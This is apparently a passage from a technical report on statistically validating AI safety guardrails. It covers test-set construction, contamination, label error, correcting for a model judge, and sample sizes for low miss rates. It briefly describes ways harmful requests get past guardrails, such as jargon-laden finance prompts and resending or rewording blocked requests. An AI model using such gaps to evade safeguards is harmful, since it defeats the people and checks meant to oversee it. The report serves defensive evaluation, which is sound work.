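Specialised subjects can cause a similar drop. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ExpGuard*, built a test set of 2,275 items from finance, medicine and law. One prompt asks for ways to hide high "haircuts" in asset valuations. In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's assumed value to allow for risk, so the prompt seeks help with misleading investors, but a guardrail that doesn't know the term may let it pass. Choi and colleagues report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For prompts, their scores include these:

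| Guardrail | Average F1 on six public benchmarks | F1 on finance, medicine and law |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI Moderation** | 36.7% | 0.5% |
| **ShieldGemma** | 68.4% | 17.3% |
| **Llama Guard 3** | 78.9% | 71.1% |
| **WildGuard** | 84.2% | 84.4% |

WildGuard did equally well on both, so technical language does not lower every guardrail's score. OpenAI Moderation's score is so low that a narrower definition of harm is probably part of the reason. For example, the specialised set counts unqualified professional advice as harmful, and many moderation tools don't check for that.

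*CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) tested three open guardrails on 13 public datasets, several of which consist of attacks. Averaged over the datasets, the guardrails' miss rates ranged from 46% to 59% and their false-block rates from 6% to 10%. A developer who claims a miss rate of 1% therefore has to show that the test data match the service where the guardrail will run.

### Defining harm and dividing up the conditions

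The developer should first write down what counts as harmful, with borderline examples. Choi and colleagues label a question about risk-free "arbitrage betting" as harmful because many betting platforms forbid it, though they note that it isn't always illegal. Another company's policy could reasonably allow the question. Without a written rule, if the guardrail allows the question, one labeller may record a correct pass and another a miss.

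The definition also has to state what information the labeller may use. AgentDojo's labels depend on whether an instruction came from the user or an attacker, but Ray gave a panel of models from seven vendors only the text and asked how risky it was. The models agreed more with one another than with the labels. Ray cautions that they might share blind spots, but the text of some planted instructions doesn't show where they came from.

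A tester also needs a rule for scoring outputs that are not verdicts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) reports that two guardrails sometimes wrote harmful content instead of classifying the prompt. Counting such outputs as misses is the safe choice.

Next, the developer lists the operating conditions and divides them into strata, which are groups of similar items. For the example guardrail, the strata could be defined by topic (fraud, cyberattacks or weapons), format (question, pasted document or code), length (one message, a few messages or a long conversation) and type of English (fluent or non-native). Few developers could collect enough harmful items to measure the miss rate in each of the 54 combinations, so a practical plan sets a large quota for each topic and smaller minimums for each format, length and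 type of English.

### Finding the items

The regulator Ofcom published a plan for such a test set with its *Consultation* (2024) on the UK accreditation scheme. It was meant for independent testing that Ofcom later dropped, but most of the plan would work for a guardrail.

Ofcom expected to use a higher proportion of harmful items than a real service would see, because harmful items are rare. In the example guardrail's traffic, 1 conversation in 10,000 is harmful, so someone would have to review 10 million random conversations to find 1,000 harmful ones. To get test items, Ofcom considered using public datasets, contractors and its legal powers to demand information. For child abuse images, it would have approached law enforcement agencies.

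Harmless items should reflect what the product will process in use. Ofcom wanted these to include extra "near-neighbours", which are legal items that share distinctive features with illegal content, such as legal pornography in a test for abuse images or religious material in a test for terrorism. For the example guardrail, a near-neighbour might be a bank employee's question about how a common fraud works. XSTest applies the same idea with 250 safe prompts that contain alarming words.

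Ofcom proposed selecting the final items by dividing a large collection into strata and sampling from each in equal proportions, with the option of taking more from some, such as near-neighbours. This prevents one plentiful kind of item from filling the set.

Commissioned items can fill gaps that live traffic leaves. Choi and colleagues collected 2,646 technical terms from Wikipedia and had a language model write short and long harmful prompts around each. They also made the harmless prompts from Wikipedia articles, which produced near-neighbours of the harmful ones with little effort. They acknowledge that generated prompts may lack the variety of real ones. Several prompts about one term also provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated prompts.

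Privacy policies or contracts sometimes forbid people from reading live traffic. Faulkner and colleagues trained models to predict whether a guardrail's verdict was correct, so that no person would have to read the text. The predictions were useful for ranking verdicts from doubtful to reliable. But on new datasets, even the best-calibrated model's confidence differed from its accuracy by about 20 percentage points on average. An operator could use such a model to decide which verdicts need a stronger automated check, but not to measure a miss rate of 1%.

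### Reading the results of an enriched set

The table shows invented results for the example guardrail. Its last column gives each stratum's share of all harmful or all harmless conversations in the live service.

| Stratum | Test items | Errors | Error rate | Live share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful: fraud** | 400 | 2 misses | 0.5% | 80% |
| **Harmful: cyberattacks** | 400 | 4 misses | 1.0% | 15% |
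| **Harmful: weapons** | 400 | 12 misses | 3.0% | 5% |
| **Harmless: near-neighbours** | 1,200 | 60 false blocks | 5.0% | 1% |
| **Harmless: ordinary** | 10,000 | 5 false blocks | 0.05% | 99% |

Adding extra harmful items to the test set doesn't distort the error rates within strata. The miss rate is calculated from the harmful items alone and the false-block rate from the harmless items alone, so neither depends on the proportion of harmful items in the set. The items in each stratum still have to resemble live conversations of that kind.

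Adding up the strata does distort the rates. The total is 18 misses in 1,200, or 1.5%, which is above the 1% limit. But a third of the harmful test items concern weapons, compared with 5% of the harmful live conversations. The developer can correct for this by weighting each stratum's miss rate mₛ by its live share wₛ:

M = Σ wₛ · mₛ = 0.80 × 0.5% + 0.15 × 1.0% + 0.05 × 3.0% = 0.7%

The same calculation reduces the false-block rate from 0.6% to 0.1%.

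Precision changes most. It was 95% in the test, where the guardrail blocked 1,182 harmful items and 65 harmless ones, but it is about 9% with the reweighted rates and the live prevalence of 1 in 10,000. F1 is calculated partly from precision, so it also depends on the proportion of harmful items. For example, a guardrail that caught 90% of harmful prompts and blocked 5% of harmless ones would have an F1 of 92% on XSTest, where 200 of the 450 prompts are harmful, but 70% on ToxicChat, where about 7% are toxic. Some of the differences in F1 between Choi and colleagues' test set and the public ones may therefore come from different proportions of harmful items.

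The weights can be wrong, because even a large random sample of live traffic contains few harmful conversations. If weapons made up 20% of harmful conversations and fraud 65%, the guardrail's miss rate would be 1.1% and it would fail. The developer should therefore calculate M for several plausible sets of weights. In an average, a missed weapons conversation also counts the same as a missed fraud conversation. This guardrail misses 3% of weapons conversations, so it needs a separate limit for that topic.

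### Keeping the set unseen

A guardrail trained on the test items can score well by memorising them. Researchers call this contamination, and public benchmarks are especially prone to it because anyone can train on them.

Young compared ten guardrails on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B, which had the highest accuracy overall, fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest gap, 6.5 percentage points. Contamination may explain part of these gaps, but many of the new prompts disguised harmful requests as business or research, so they may have been harder. With only 145 new prompts, the margin of error for accuracy on them is about 8 points either way.

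*GuardNet* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which a detector called protectai-v2 had a perfect F1 on a benchmark that overlaps with public data and an F1 of zero on 200 unseen prompts. *GuardNet* treats this as evidence of memorisation. The unseen prompts may also have tested for something the detector was not designed to detect. They came from a collection of harmful and harmless requests, and a tool for spotting attacks might not flag a harmful request made openly.

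Testing for contamination afterwards is a weak remedy. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark for multilingual models, notes that researchers can sometimes detect contamination but can never undo it, and keeps its own test set private. Further training can also hide the signs of contamination. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), more reinforcement learning lowered one detection method's average score from about 56% to 53%, where 50% is no better than guessing. A different method still scored 88% after a shorter period of this training, so detection can work, but an assessor cannot rely on it.

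Withholding the set from the start, as Ofcom proposed, is safer. Ofcom noted that this might fail for abuse images, because there are few sources and developers may already have trained on much of the same material. It suggested further testing on data collected after the developer had submitted its product. A guardrail assessor can do the same with conversations that took place after the developer froze the version under test.

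For the example guardrail, an independent custodian could hold the test set and report only the totals for each stratum. The developer would build a separate set for its own experiments. If the guardrail ran on the developer's servers, every test would send the items to the developer, so the custodian should run a copy elsewhere or have a contract that forbids the developer from keeping them. The custodian should also limit the number of attempts, because a developer who tests 20 versions and keeps the best will partly be selecting for luck, even without seeing the items.

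A withheld test set still goes out of date. Ofcom expected to add new kinds of data as technology changed and to adjust the mix as the content on services shifted. Attackers change their methods even faster, so adversarial items need to be collected separately and on their own schedule.

### Labelling and checking the labels

At least two people who know the subject should label each item separately, without seeing the guardrail's verdict, and a third should settle disagreements using the written definition. Researchers often report agreement as Cohen's kappa:

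κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Young reports 0.89 for the new prompts, and by a common convention anything above 0.80 is "almost perfect". But if half the items are harmful, a kappa of 0.89 means the labellers disagree on about 5.5% of all items. That is more than five times the miss rate the example guardrail's developer wants to measure, so the result could depend on how the third person settles the disputes.

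Choi and colleagues had three language models from different developers label each item. Team members who had worked in banking then checked the finance labels. Kappa between the models and these experts was 0.89 for prompts and 0.98 for responses, but the experts were revising existing labels, which makes agreement more likely than if they had labelled from scratch. No medical or legal expert checked the labels for the other two subjects.

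The researchers also discarded 4.8% of the generated items because no two models chose the same category. Discarding these items makes the labels cleaner but the test easier. Suppose the example guardrail missed 1% of the remaining items and 10% of the discarded ones. Its miss rate on the full set would be 1.4%, but the measured rate would be 1%. A developer should keep disputed items and report the miss rate both with and without them.

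Ofcom planned to inspect random samples of datasets that were too large to check completely. Its checks included searching for duplicates, comparing items with a known standard, and confirming that a terrorism dataset had enough material about each banned organisation. Random inspection finds careless labelling but cannot show that errors are very rare. If 1% of labels were wrong, a reviewer who checked 300 would still have about a 5% chance of finding no errors.

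### Why 2% label error rules out a 0.1% claim

Suppose a developer claims a miss rate of 0.1% and tests the guardrail on 10,000 conversations labelled harmful. If 2% of those labels are wrong, 200 of the conversations are harmless. A guardrail that performs as claimed misses about 10 of the 9,800 harmful ones and correctly allows nearly all of the 200 harmless ones. Both groups count as misses, about 210 in total, so the measured miss rate is about 2.1%.

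Experts could recheck those 210 and remove the harmless ones, but that corrects only the errors that count against the guardrail. Labellers also mark harmful conversations as harmless. Suppose they do this to 200 of 10,000 harmful conversations, which are then left out of the harmful part of the set. The guardrail misses about 10 of the remaining 9,800, a measured miss rate of 0.1%. The true rate is also about 0.1% if the guardrail would have caught all 200, but 2.1% if it would have missed them all. The test result is the same in both cases. The higher rate is plausible because a request subtle enough to mislead a labeller may well get past a guardrail.

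Subtracting the average label error would help only if the developer knew that error very precisely. Estimating a 2% error rate to within 0.1 percentage points, at 95% confidence, requires rechecking about 75,000 labels. The example guardrail's 1% limit is more realistic, but testing against it also requires labels that are wrong much less than 1% of the time.

### Correcting for a model judge

Developers often use a language model to label items because it is cheap. If they know how often this judge is wrong, they can correct the total with a formula that the researchers Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives a version for failure rates. It also works for the share of harmful items in a group:

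True share = (share the judge marks harmful − F) / (T − F)

T is the share of harmful items that the judge marks harmful, and F is the share of harmless items that it marks harmful. To estimate T and F, people label a calibration set, a smaller set of items that the judge has also labelled.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) provides realistic values of T and F from another task, in which GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments from reviews of scientific papers were similar. The model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs (T = 87.1%) and wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar ones (F = 3.2%).

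Suppose a judge with those error rates labels 2,000 test conversations, of which the guardrail blocked 1,000 and allowed 1,000. The judge marks 850 of the blocked conversations and 40 of the allowed ones as harmful. If the judge's labels are all correct, the guardrail missed 40 of 890 harmful conversations, or 4.5%. Applying the formula to each group gives about 974 harmful conversations among the blocked and 10 among the allowed, so the corrected miss rate is 1.0%.

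This estimate is very sensitive to the number of mistakes the judge made. If it had made two mistakes on the 94 pairs instead of three, the corrected miss rate would be 2.2%. With four, the formula would give a negative number of misses. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) therefore calculates a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from the calibration set. In one of its examples, an interval less than 10 percentage points wide required about 200 calibration items, even with an unlimited test set.

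They recommend starting with a small pilot, then collecting more of whichever kind of item contributes most to the uncertainty. Among the conversations a good guardrail allows, that would be the harmless ones, because nearly all the judge's alarms there are false. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction also becomes unstable if T and F are close, because the formula then divides by a number near zero.

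The formula assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rate across all conversations. This is doubtful for a guardrail, since the harmful conversations it allows are likely to be the hardest to recognise. If the judge recognised only 40% of those, the corrected miss rate in the example would be 2.2% instead of 1.0%. The developer should therefore calibrate the judge separately on blocked and allowed conversations. Lee and colleagues also treat the human labels as correct, so the correction cannot remove errors in those labels.

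A judge that finds no failures is no more reassuring. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that a judge for AI agents that handle transactions caught only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. When such a judge reports a 0% failure rate, nobody can put an upper limit on the true rate without independent human labels, because a judge that never flagged anything would give the same result. For the example guardrail, people should label all 1,200 harmful items and all 1,200 near-neighbours. The developer can use a judge to search live traffic for candidates to add to the next set.

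## How many test cases a claim needs

Even with perfect labels, a test measures the miss rate only on the conversations in it. If the example guardrail catches all 50 harmful conversations in a test, its true miss rate could still be 5%, because a guardrail that misses one in 20 will catch 50 in a row about 8% of the time. A test with more harmful conversations can confirm a lower miss rate.

### The zero-failure test

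In the simplest test, the assessor fixes the number of harmful items in advance and passes the guardrail only if it misses none of them. If the true miss rate is p, the guardrail catches any one item with probability 1 − p and all n items with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, provided the items are independent. For 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most p, that probability must be no more than 5%. Solving for n gives:

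n ≥ ln(1 − confidence) / ln(1 − p)

For a 1% limit, ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 is 298.1, so the test needs 299 items.

| Limit on the miss rate | Items for 95% confidence | Items for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 29 | 44 |
| **1%** | 299 | 459 |
| **0.1%** | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| **0.01%** | 29,956 | 46,050 |

At 95% confidence, n is close to 3/p, which statisticians call the rule of three. So in the example, confirming a limit of one miss a year would take more than 100,000 harmful conversations, about three years' worth, without a miss. The formula also works for false blocks, where confirming a 0.1% limit takes 2,995 harmless conversations with none blocked.

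Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that 95% confidence means that if the failure rate were above the limit, there would be at most a 5% chance of seeing no failures in the test. People often misread it as a 95% probability that the system meets the limit. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, describe it as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the requirement holds, but that chance also depends on how likely the requirement was to hold before the test.

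Suppose developers submit 100 guardrails, of which 90 have a miss rate just above 1% and ten have a miss rate of 0.1%. On average, about 4.5 of the 90 and 7.4 of the ten would pass the 299-item test. More than a third of the guardrails that passed would therefore have a miss rate above 1%.

### Allowing for misses

A test can allow some misses if it has more items. The table shows how many items a test needs to confirm a 1% limit with 95% confidence, and how often each of two good guardrails would pass.

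| Misses allowed | Harmful items | Chance of passing with a true miss rate of 0.5% | Chance of passing with a true miss rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| **1** | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| **2** | 628 | 39% | 97% |
| **5** | 1,049 | 57% | Over 99% |
| **12** | 1,941 | 82% | Over 99% |

The assessor has to choose a row before the test. Suppose the assessor plans to stop after 299 items if there are no misses but continue to 473 if there is exactly one. A guardrail with a 1% miss rate then has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%. Repeating the whole test with new items after a failure is worse, because two attempts at the 299-item test give the same guardrail almost a 10% chance.

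After any test, the assessor can calculate the confidence bound exactly. For k misses in n items, the exact binomial bound (or Clopper–Pearson bound) is the value U that solves:

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ (n choose i) · Uⁱ · (1 − U)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 1 − confidence

The left side is the probability of seeing k or fewer misses in n test cases if the true miss rate is U. In a spreadsheet, BETA.INV(0.95, k+1, n−k) gives U at 95% confidence.

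With 15 failures in 300 tests, the measured failure rate is 5%, but the 95% upper confidence bound is 7.6%. The Chinese standard for generative AI allows this result in its refusal tests, so a pass does not show with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is 5% or lower. The standard would have to allow no more than eight failures in 300 for a pass to show that.

In the invented test results for the example guardrail, each topic has 400 conversations, which gives a bound of 1.6% for fraud (2 misses), 2.3% for cyberattacks (4 misses) and 4.8% for weapons (12 misses). Weighted by each topic's share of live traffic, the measured miss rate was 0.7%, but a standard approximation puts the 95% bound on the weighted rate at about 1.2%, so the test does not support the claim that the rate is below 1%.

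More than 90% of the uncertainty in the weighted rate comes from fraud, because fraud makes up 80% of harmful traffic. With 1,600 fraud conversations and the same error rates, the bound would fall to about 0.97%. Extra weapons conversations would hardly change the bound, though they would help with a separate limit for weapons. The approximation is rough when a topic has only two misses, so a real safety case should leave more room below the limit.

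The false-block claim fails too. The weighted rate was almost exactly 0.1%, which is the limit itself, and the bound is about 0.14%.

### Planning for both kinds of wrong decision

The zero-failure test limits the risk of accepting a bad guardrail, but not the risk of rejecting a good one. A guardrail with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the 1% that the claim allows, fails the 299-item test 78% of the time.

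Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, describe the standard remedy, which is to choose the size of the test and the number of failures so as to control both risks. The developer and assessor need to agree on four numbers:

- the miss rate that the test should reject, such as 1%
- the greatest acceptable chance of passing a guardrail that bad, such as 5%
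- a better miss rate that the test should accept, such as 0.5%
- the least acceptable chance of passing a guardrail that good, such as 80%

The developer can then increase the number of allowed misses until the test meets both conditions. With these numbers, the smallest test has 1,941 harmful items and allows 12 misses. If the developer expects a true miss rate of 0.1%, a test with 473 items and one allowed miss gives a 92% chance of passing. A developer can therefore use a smaller test by making the guardrail much better than the claim requires.

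The developer can estimate the true miss rate from its own development set before running the test. If the estimate is 0.9%, no test of practical size is likely to confirm a 1% limit, and the developer should improve the guardrail or claim a higher limit.

### Variants of one prompt

All these calculations assume that the items are independent. Test builders often start from a few seed prompts and have a language model rewrite each one many times. If the guardrail misses one version, it will probably miss others, so each new version adds less information than a new prompt.

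Survey statisticians adjust for this with the design effect. If each seed has m variants and the correlation between their results is ρ, the effective number of independent items is:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

Suppose a test has 3,000 items made from 100 seeds, with 30 variants per seed and a correlation of 0.5 between variants of the same seed. The design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.5, or 15.5, so the test is equivalent to about 194 independent items. If the guardrail misses none, the result supports an upper limit of about 1.5% on the miss rate, rather than the 0.1% that 3,000 independent items would support.

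The developer cannot estimate the correlation from a test without misses, because every result is the same. It could estimate the correlation from an earlier test of a weaker version, or assume the worst case of perfect correlation. Under that assumption, the 3,000 items would count as 100 independent items and support a limit of about 3%. A better plan is to write more seeds. With 1,500 seeds, two variants each and the same correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 items would count as 2,000.

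Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, cite earlier findings that even small departures from independence can significantly affect a software reliability estimate. A guardrail's test items can also be related without sharing a seed, for example if one contractor wrote them all or they came from the same few users.

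### Verdicts that vary between runs

If a guardrail's verdict can change when someone resends a request, the claim has to specify whether its limit applies to one request or to a user who keeps trying, because the two need different tests.

To show that the miss rate for single requests is at most 1%, the tester sends 299 different requests once each. To show that at most 1% of requests get through within ten attempts, the tester sends each of the 299 requests ten times, for 2,990 runs, and counts a failure if any attempt gets through. Sending 2,990 different requests once each would support a limit of about 0.1% for single requests but would provide little evidence about repeated attempts. Users who reword their requests to get past the guardrail count as attackers, and a random sample does not cover them.

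Repeated runs cannot replace different requests. Suppose a tester sends 30 requests 100 times each and sees no misses. If the guardrail always gives the same verdict on the same text, the 3,000 runs count as only 30 test cases and support an upper limit of 9.5% on the miss rate.

The NIST guidance *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) explains how to analyse repeated runs. Running each question more times can make an estimate for the wider population of questions more precise, but the choice of questions still adds uncertainty.

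The guidance also demonstrates generalised linear mixed models, which estimate each question's difficulty and each system's ability, and can separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the guidance, gives the example of two question sets on which a group of language models averaged about 83%. One set had word problems about simple tables and the other had logical arguments to check. Compared with the logical arguments, the language models' results on the table problems varied less between runs of the same problem but more from one problem to another.

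If a guardrail judged the same request inconsistently, an attacker could get a blocked request through by resending it. Variation between requests would suggest that the guardrail handles particular requests poorly. The method often gives narrower margins of error than simpler ones, but it requires more assumptions. NIST demonstrated it on 22 language models and three benchmarks. A test of one guardrail with no misses would provide almost no information about which items are difficult, so the exact binomial bound is the safer choice for the main claim.

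### Choosing thresholds and versions

The developer should fix the threshold before the final test. A developer who sees the test results first can look for a threshold at which both the miss rate and the false-block rate happen to pass. Each rate has a 5% risk of a wrong pass, and the two risks could then add up to 10%. The problem gets worse if the developer adjusts several settings, such as a separate threshold for each topic, because there are more ways to fit the guardrail to the test items.

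A developer can set the threshold from data and still get a valid bound by using the lowest score in a sample of independent harmful conversations. With a sample of 299, the true miss rate can exceed 1% only if none of them came from the lowest-scoring 1% of harmful conversations. The chance of this is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%, the same as in the zero-failure test. Conformal methods use similar reasoning. The bound holds only if the developer commits to the rule beforehand and resists the temptation to discard a low score as an outlier when the resulting threshold blocks too many harmless conversations.

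A developer who tests several versions and picks the best needs to correct for the number tested. If 20 versions each miss exactly 1% and their results are independent, there is about a 64% chance that at least one passes the 299-item test. To keep the total risk at 5%, the developer can divide it by 20 and test each version at 99.75% confidence, which takes 597 items. Choosing the version on development data and running the final test once is usually less work.

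### Requiring every category to pass

No correction for multiple testing is necessary if the guardrail has to pass in every category. The Chinese standard lists 31 risks, and a zero-failure test for each at a 1% limit would take 31 × 299, or 9,269 items. If the guardrail's miss rate is above 1% for one risk, it has at most a 5% chance of passing that risk's test, and it can't be certified without passing. The other 30 tests can only make wrongful certification less likely.

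However, even a good guardrail would probably fail this requirement. One with a true miss rate of 0.1% for every risk would have to catch all 9,269 items to pass, and would do so only about once in 10,600 attempts. With 1,049 items for each risk and five misses allowed per risk, the same guardrail would pass about 98% of the time, but the test would need 32,519 items. An assessor who cannot test that many could set a strict limit for the most dangerous risks and looser limits for the rest.

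A developer who advertises only the risk categories that the guardrail passed needs to correct for multiple testing, because a guardrail that missed 1% of cases in all 31 categories would still pass one or two by luck.

### Rates too low to test

As the limit falls, the number of items needed quickly becomes impractical. At 100 harmful conversations a day, confirming a 0.01% miss rate would take all the harmful conversations from 300 days, and the developer would have to find and label each one.

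Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago. Butler and Finelli considered a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, which implies a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours. Testing one copy until it failed would take more than a million years on average. Testing 10,000 copies at once until one failed would still take 114 years.

Fixing faults and extrapolating the improvement does not solve the problem. Butler and Finelli applied this method to a program whose failure rate fell from 98% to 0.08% per input over six successive versions. They calculated that reaching the reliability of their flight example would have required removing 23 faults, and that finding the last one would have taken about 340,000 years. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the trend would continue.

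Butler and Finelli found one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but can process them quickly. If each input takes a tenth of a second to test, a system with ten inputs a second would need 1.14 million years of testing, but a system with one input a month would need only 16 days. A guardrail has some of this advantage, because it receives one harmful conversation every 14 minutes in the example, while a computer can run a large test set in hours. Collecting new, independent conversations with reliable labels takes longer. Butler and Finelli warned of a similar problem, that testers also need time to decide whether each output is correct.

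Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached much the same conclusion using Bayesian statistics, which updates a prior belief with evidence. They showed that if an observer with no particular prior belief sees a system run for 1,000 hours without failure, there is an even chance that it will run for another 1,000 hours without failure. By the same reasoning, a guardrail that catches 299 harmful conversations out of 299 has about an even chance of catching all of the next 299, which would arrive within three days in the example.

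They also found that debugging brought diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. In one command and control system, almost 12 times as much testing raised the estimated mean time to failure by a factor of only 3.6. Guardrail developers should expect similarly diminishing returns, because the common kinds of miss will be the easiest to find and fix.

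### Why two guardrails don't multiply

Multiplying the miss rates of two guardrails gives their combined miss rate only if their errors are independent. If they were independent and each guardrail missed 1%, together they would miss 0.01%, and a developer could run two smaller tests instead of one with 29,956 items. Butler and Finelli reject this reasoning for software because nobody can confirm that the errors are independent without the testing the developer wants to avoid.

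Littlewood and Strigini explain why two components are unlikely to fail independently, even if separate teams build them. Some inputs are harder than others, so when one component fails, the other is more likely to fail too. Suppose 98% of harmful conversations are easy and both guardrails always catch them, while each guardrail misses half of the difficult 2%. Each then has a miss rate of 1%. Even if their errors on the difficult conversations are independent, both miss a quarter of those, so the combined miss rate is 0.5%, rather than the 0.01% expected if their errors were independent across all harmful conversations.

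Using two guardrails still halves the misses in this example, but the developer has to test them as one system and claim only what that test supports.

### The IEC 61508 test numbers

IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, divides safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. For functions that act only when needed, the standard limits the probability of failure per demand. For a guardrail, a demand is roughly a harmful conversation.

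Annex D of part 7 lists how many demands existing software must have handled without failure to qualify for each level. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reproduce the figures, while Ladkin and Littlewood's table gives numbers ten times lower:

| Level | Probability of failure per demand | Annex D, 95% confidence | Annex D, 99% confidence | Ladkin and Littlewood, 95% confidence |
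|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SIL 1** | 1% to 10% | 300 | 460 | 30 |
| **SIL 2** | 0.1% to 1% | 3,000 | 4,600 | 300 |
| **SIL 3** | 0.01% to 0.1% | 30,000 | 46,000 | 3,000 |
| **SIL 4** | 0.001% to 0.01% | 300,000 | 460,000 | 30,000 |

Both tables use the rule of three, but Annex D requires enough demands to confirm the lowest failure rate in each range, while Ladkin and Littlewood require only enough to confirm the highest. The example guardrail's 299 conversations would therefore be about enough for SIL 2 in their table but only for SIL 1 in Annex D. A vendor who says that a guardrail "meets the SIL 2 failure rate" should state which rate it tested.

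Annex D is informative, so it sets no requirements, and meeting its numbers is not enough to claim a SIL. Ladkin and Littlewood note that the standard mainly recommends software development methods and does not require developers to demonstrate the software's reliability. The current edition dates from 2010. According to Genorma's *IEC 61508-7 ED3*, a third edition will revise Annex D. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date.

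Ladkin and Littlewood object to developers who simply put their operating hours into the formula. They require evidence that the failures follow the assumed statistical process, that the tester detects every failure, and that future inputs have exactly the same distribution as past ones. The last condition is not met if, for example, no input in the test history triggers a maintenance mode in which the software stops doing its normal job, but inputs in the new service occasionally do. The software will then fail at a rate that the history could not reveal.

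They also describe a developer who assured assessors that its software did not depend on GPS. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly. A guardrail could also have a hidden dependency, such as a translation service that it calls for some languages.

Daniels and Tudor go further and reject most statistical claims about software reliability. They argue that a program's chance of success is not constant. A program that mishandles leap days could run for 35,040 hours without failing, from 1 March 2016 to 28 February 2020, and then fail the next day. They would rather developers produced evidence that the software is correct before it enters service.

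Their objection is weaker for a guardrail that judges each conversation separately and keeps no memory of earlier ones. Testers can then use a random sample of conversations to estimate how often the guardrail will fail on that kind of traffic. The objection still applies when the traffic changes, which can suddenly raise the miss rate. Their preferred alternative is also less useful here, because nobody can write a complete specification of a harmful conversation and prove that a classifier follows it.

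### Adding prior evidence

If testing alone would require too many cases, an assessor may want to count other evidence, such as a good record with earlier versions. Bayesian statistics allow this, but ordinary Bayesian methods require a complete prior distribution, meaning a probability for every possible miss rate. Few assessors could justify one, and when the test finds no failures, the result depends heavily on the details of the prior.

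Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference instead. The assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method uses whichever prior distribution consistent with those beliefs gives the least favourable answer. Their version can account for failures during testing because they developed it for autonomous vehicles, which occasionally crash.

Suppose a developer wants to claim a miss rate of at most 0.1%. Before the test, the assessor is 80% confident that the guardrail achieves 0.01% and has no view on the other 20%. The worst prior puts the 80% at exactly 0.01% and the remaining 20% just above 0.1%, where the guardrail breaks the claim but is most likely to pass anyway. Let θ be the 80%, ε the 0.01% and p the 0.1%. After n items without a miss, the probability that the claim holds is at least:

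θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

This method reaches 95% confidence at 1,731 items, compared with 2,995 for the ordinary zero-failure test. With a prior confidence of 90%, it needs only 830 items. With a prior confidence of 50%, it needs 3,270, more than the ordinary test. With a prior confidence of 95%, it needs none, because the assessor already has the required confidence.

The test is shorter only because of the prior. A guardrail with a miss rate just above 0.1% has almost an 18% chance of passing 1,731 items without a miss, compared with 5% for 2,995. If the assessor was wrong to be 80% confident, the shorter test is less likely to reveal the mistake.

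The 80% is hard to justify. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer started with no particular belief about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Three earlier guardrails that all achieved a 0.01% miss rate would give 4/5, or 80%. But confirming that rate would have taken about 30,000 items for each guardrail, and the new one would have to be similar enough for their record to count. A developer who has never measured a miss rate that low cannot use its track record to support one.

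An assessor also has to repeat the worst-case calculation for each new question because, as Salako and Muhammad stress, a prior can be conservative for one claim but not for another. After 1,731 items without a miss, the worst prior for the 0.1% limit gives an 81% chance of no miss in the next 1,731. The worst prior for predicting those next items puts the uncertain 20% at a miss rate of about 0.05% and gives a 79% chance. The difference is small here, but 81% is not the worst case.

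The basic method also assumes that the test items are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) and *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) extend it to tests whose results may be related.

### Extrapolating from near misses

A guardrail may catch every harmful conversation in a test but only barely catch some of them. If the threshold is 0.62, a harmful conversation that scores 0.63 is more worrying than one that scores 0.99, but the zero-failure test counts both as caught.

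*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses near misses to predict failures in language models. A model that refuses a dangerous question almost every time may still have a small probability of answering it. The paper estimates this probability for each question in a test set, then uses the highest values to forecast the highest probability in a much larger set.

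They first converted each probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics about maximums and minimums, suggests that the highest scores should follow a simple pattern in many cases. If S(ψ) is the share of questions that score above ψ, then:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

The researchers fitted this line to the ten highest scores and extended it. For example, to forecast the worst of 100,000 questions, they found the score at which S is 1 in 100,000.

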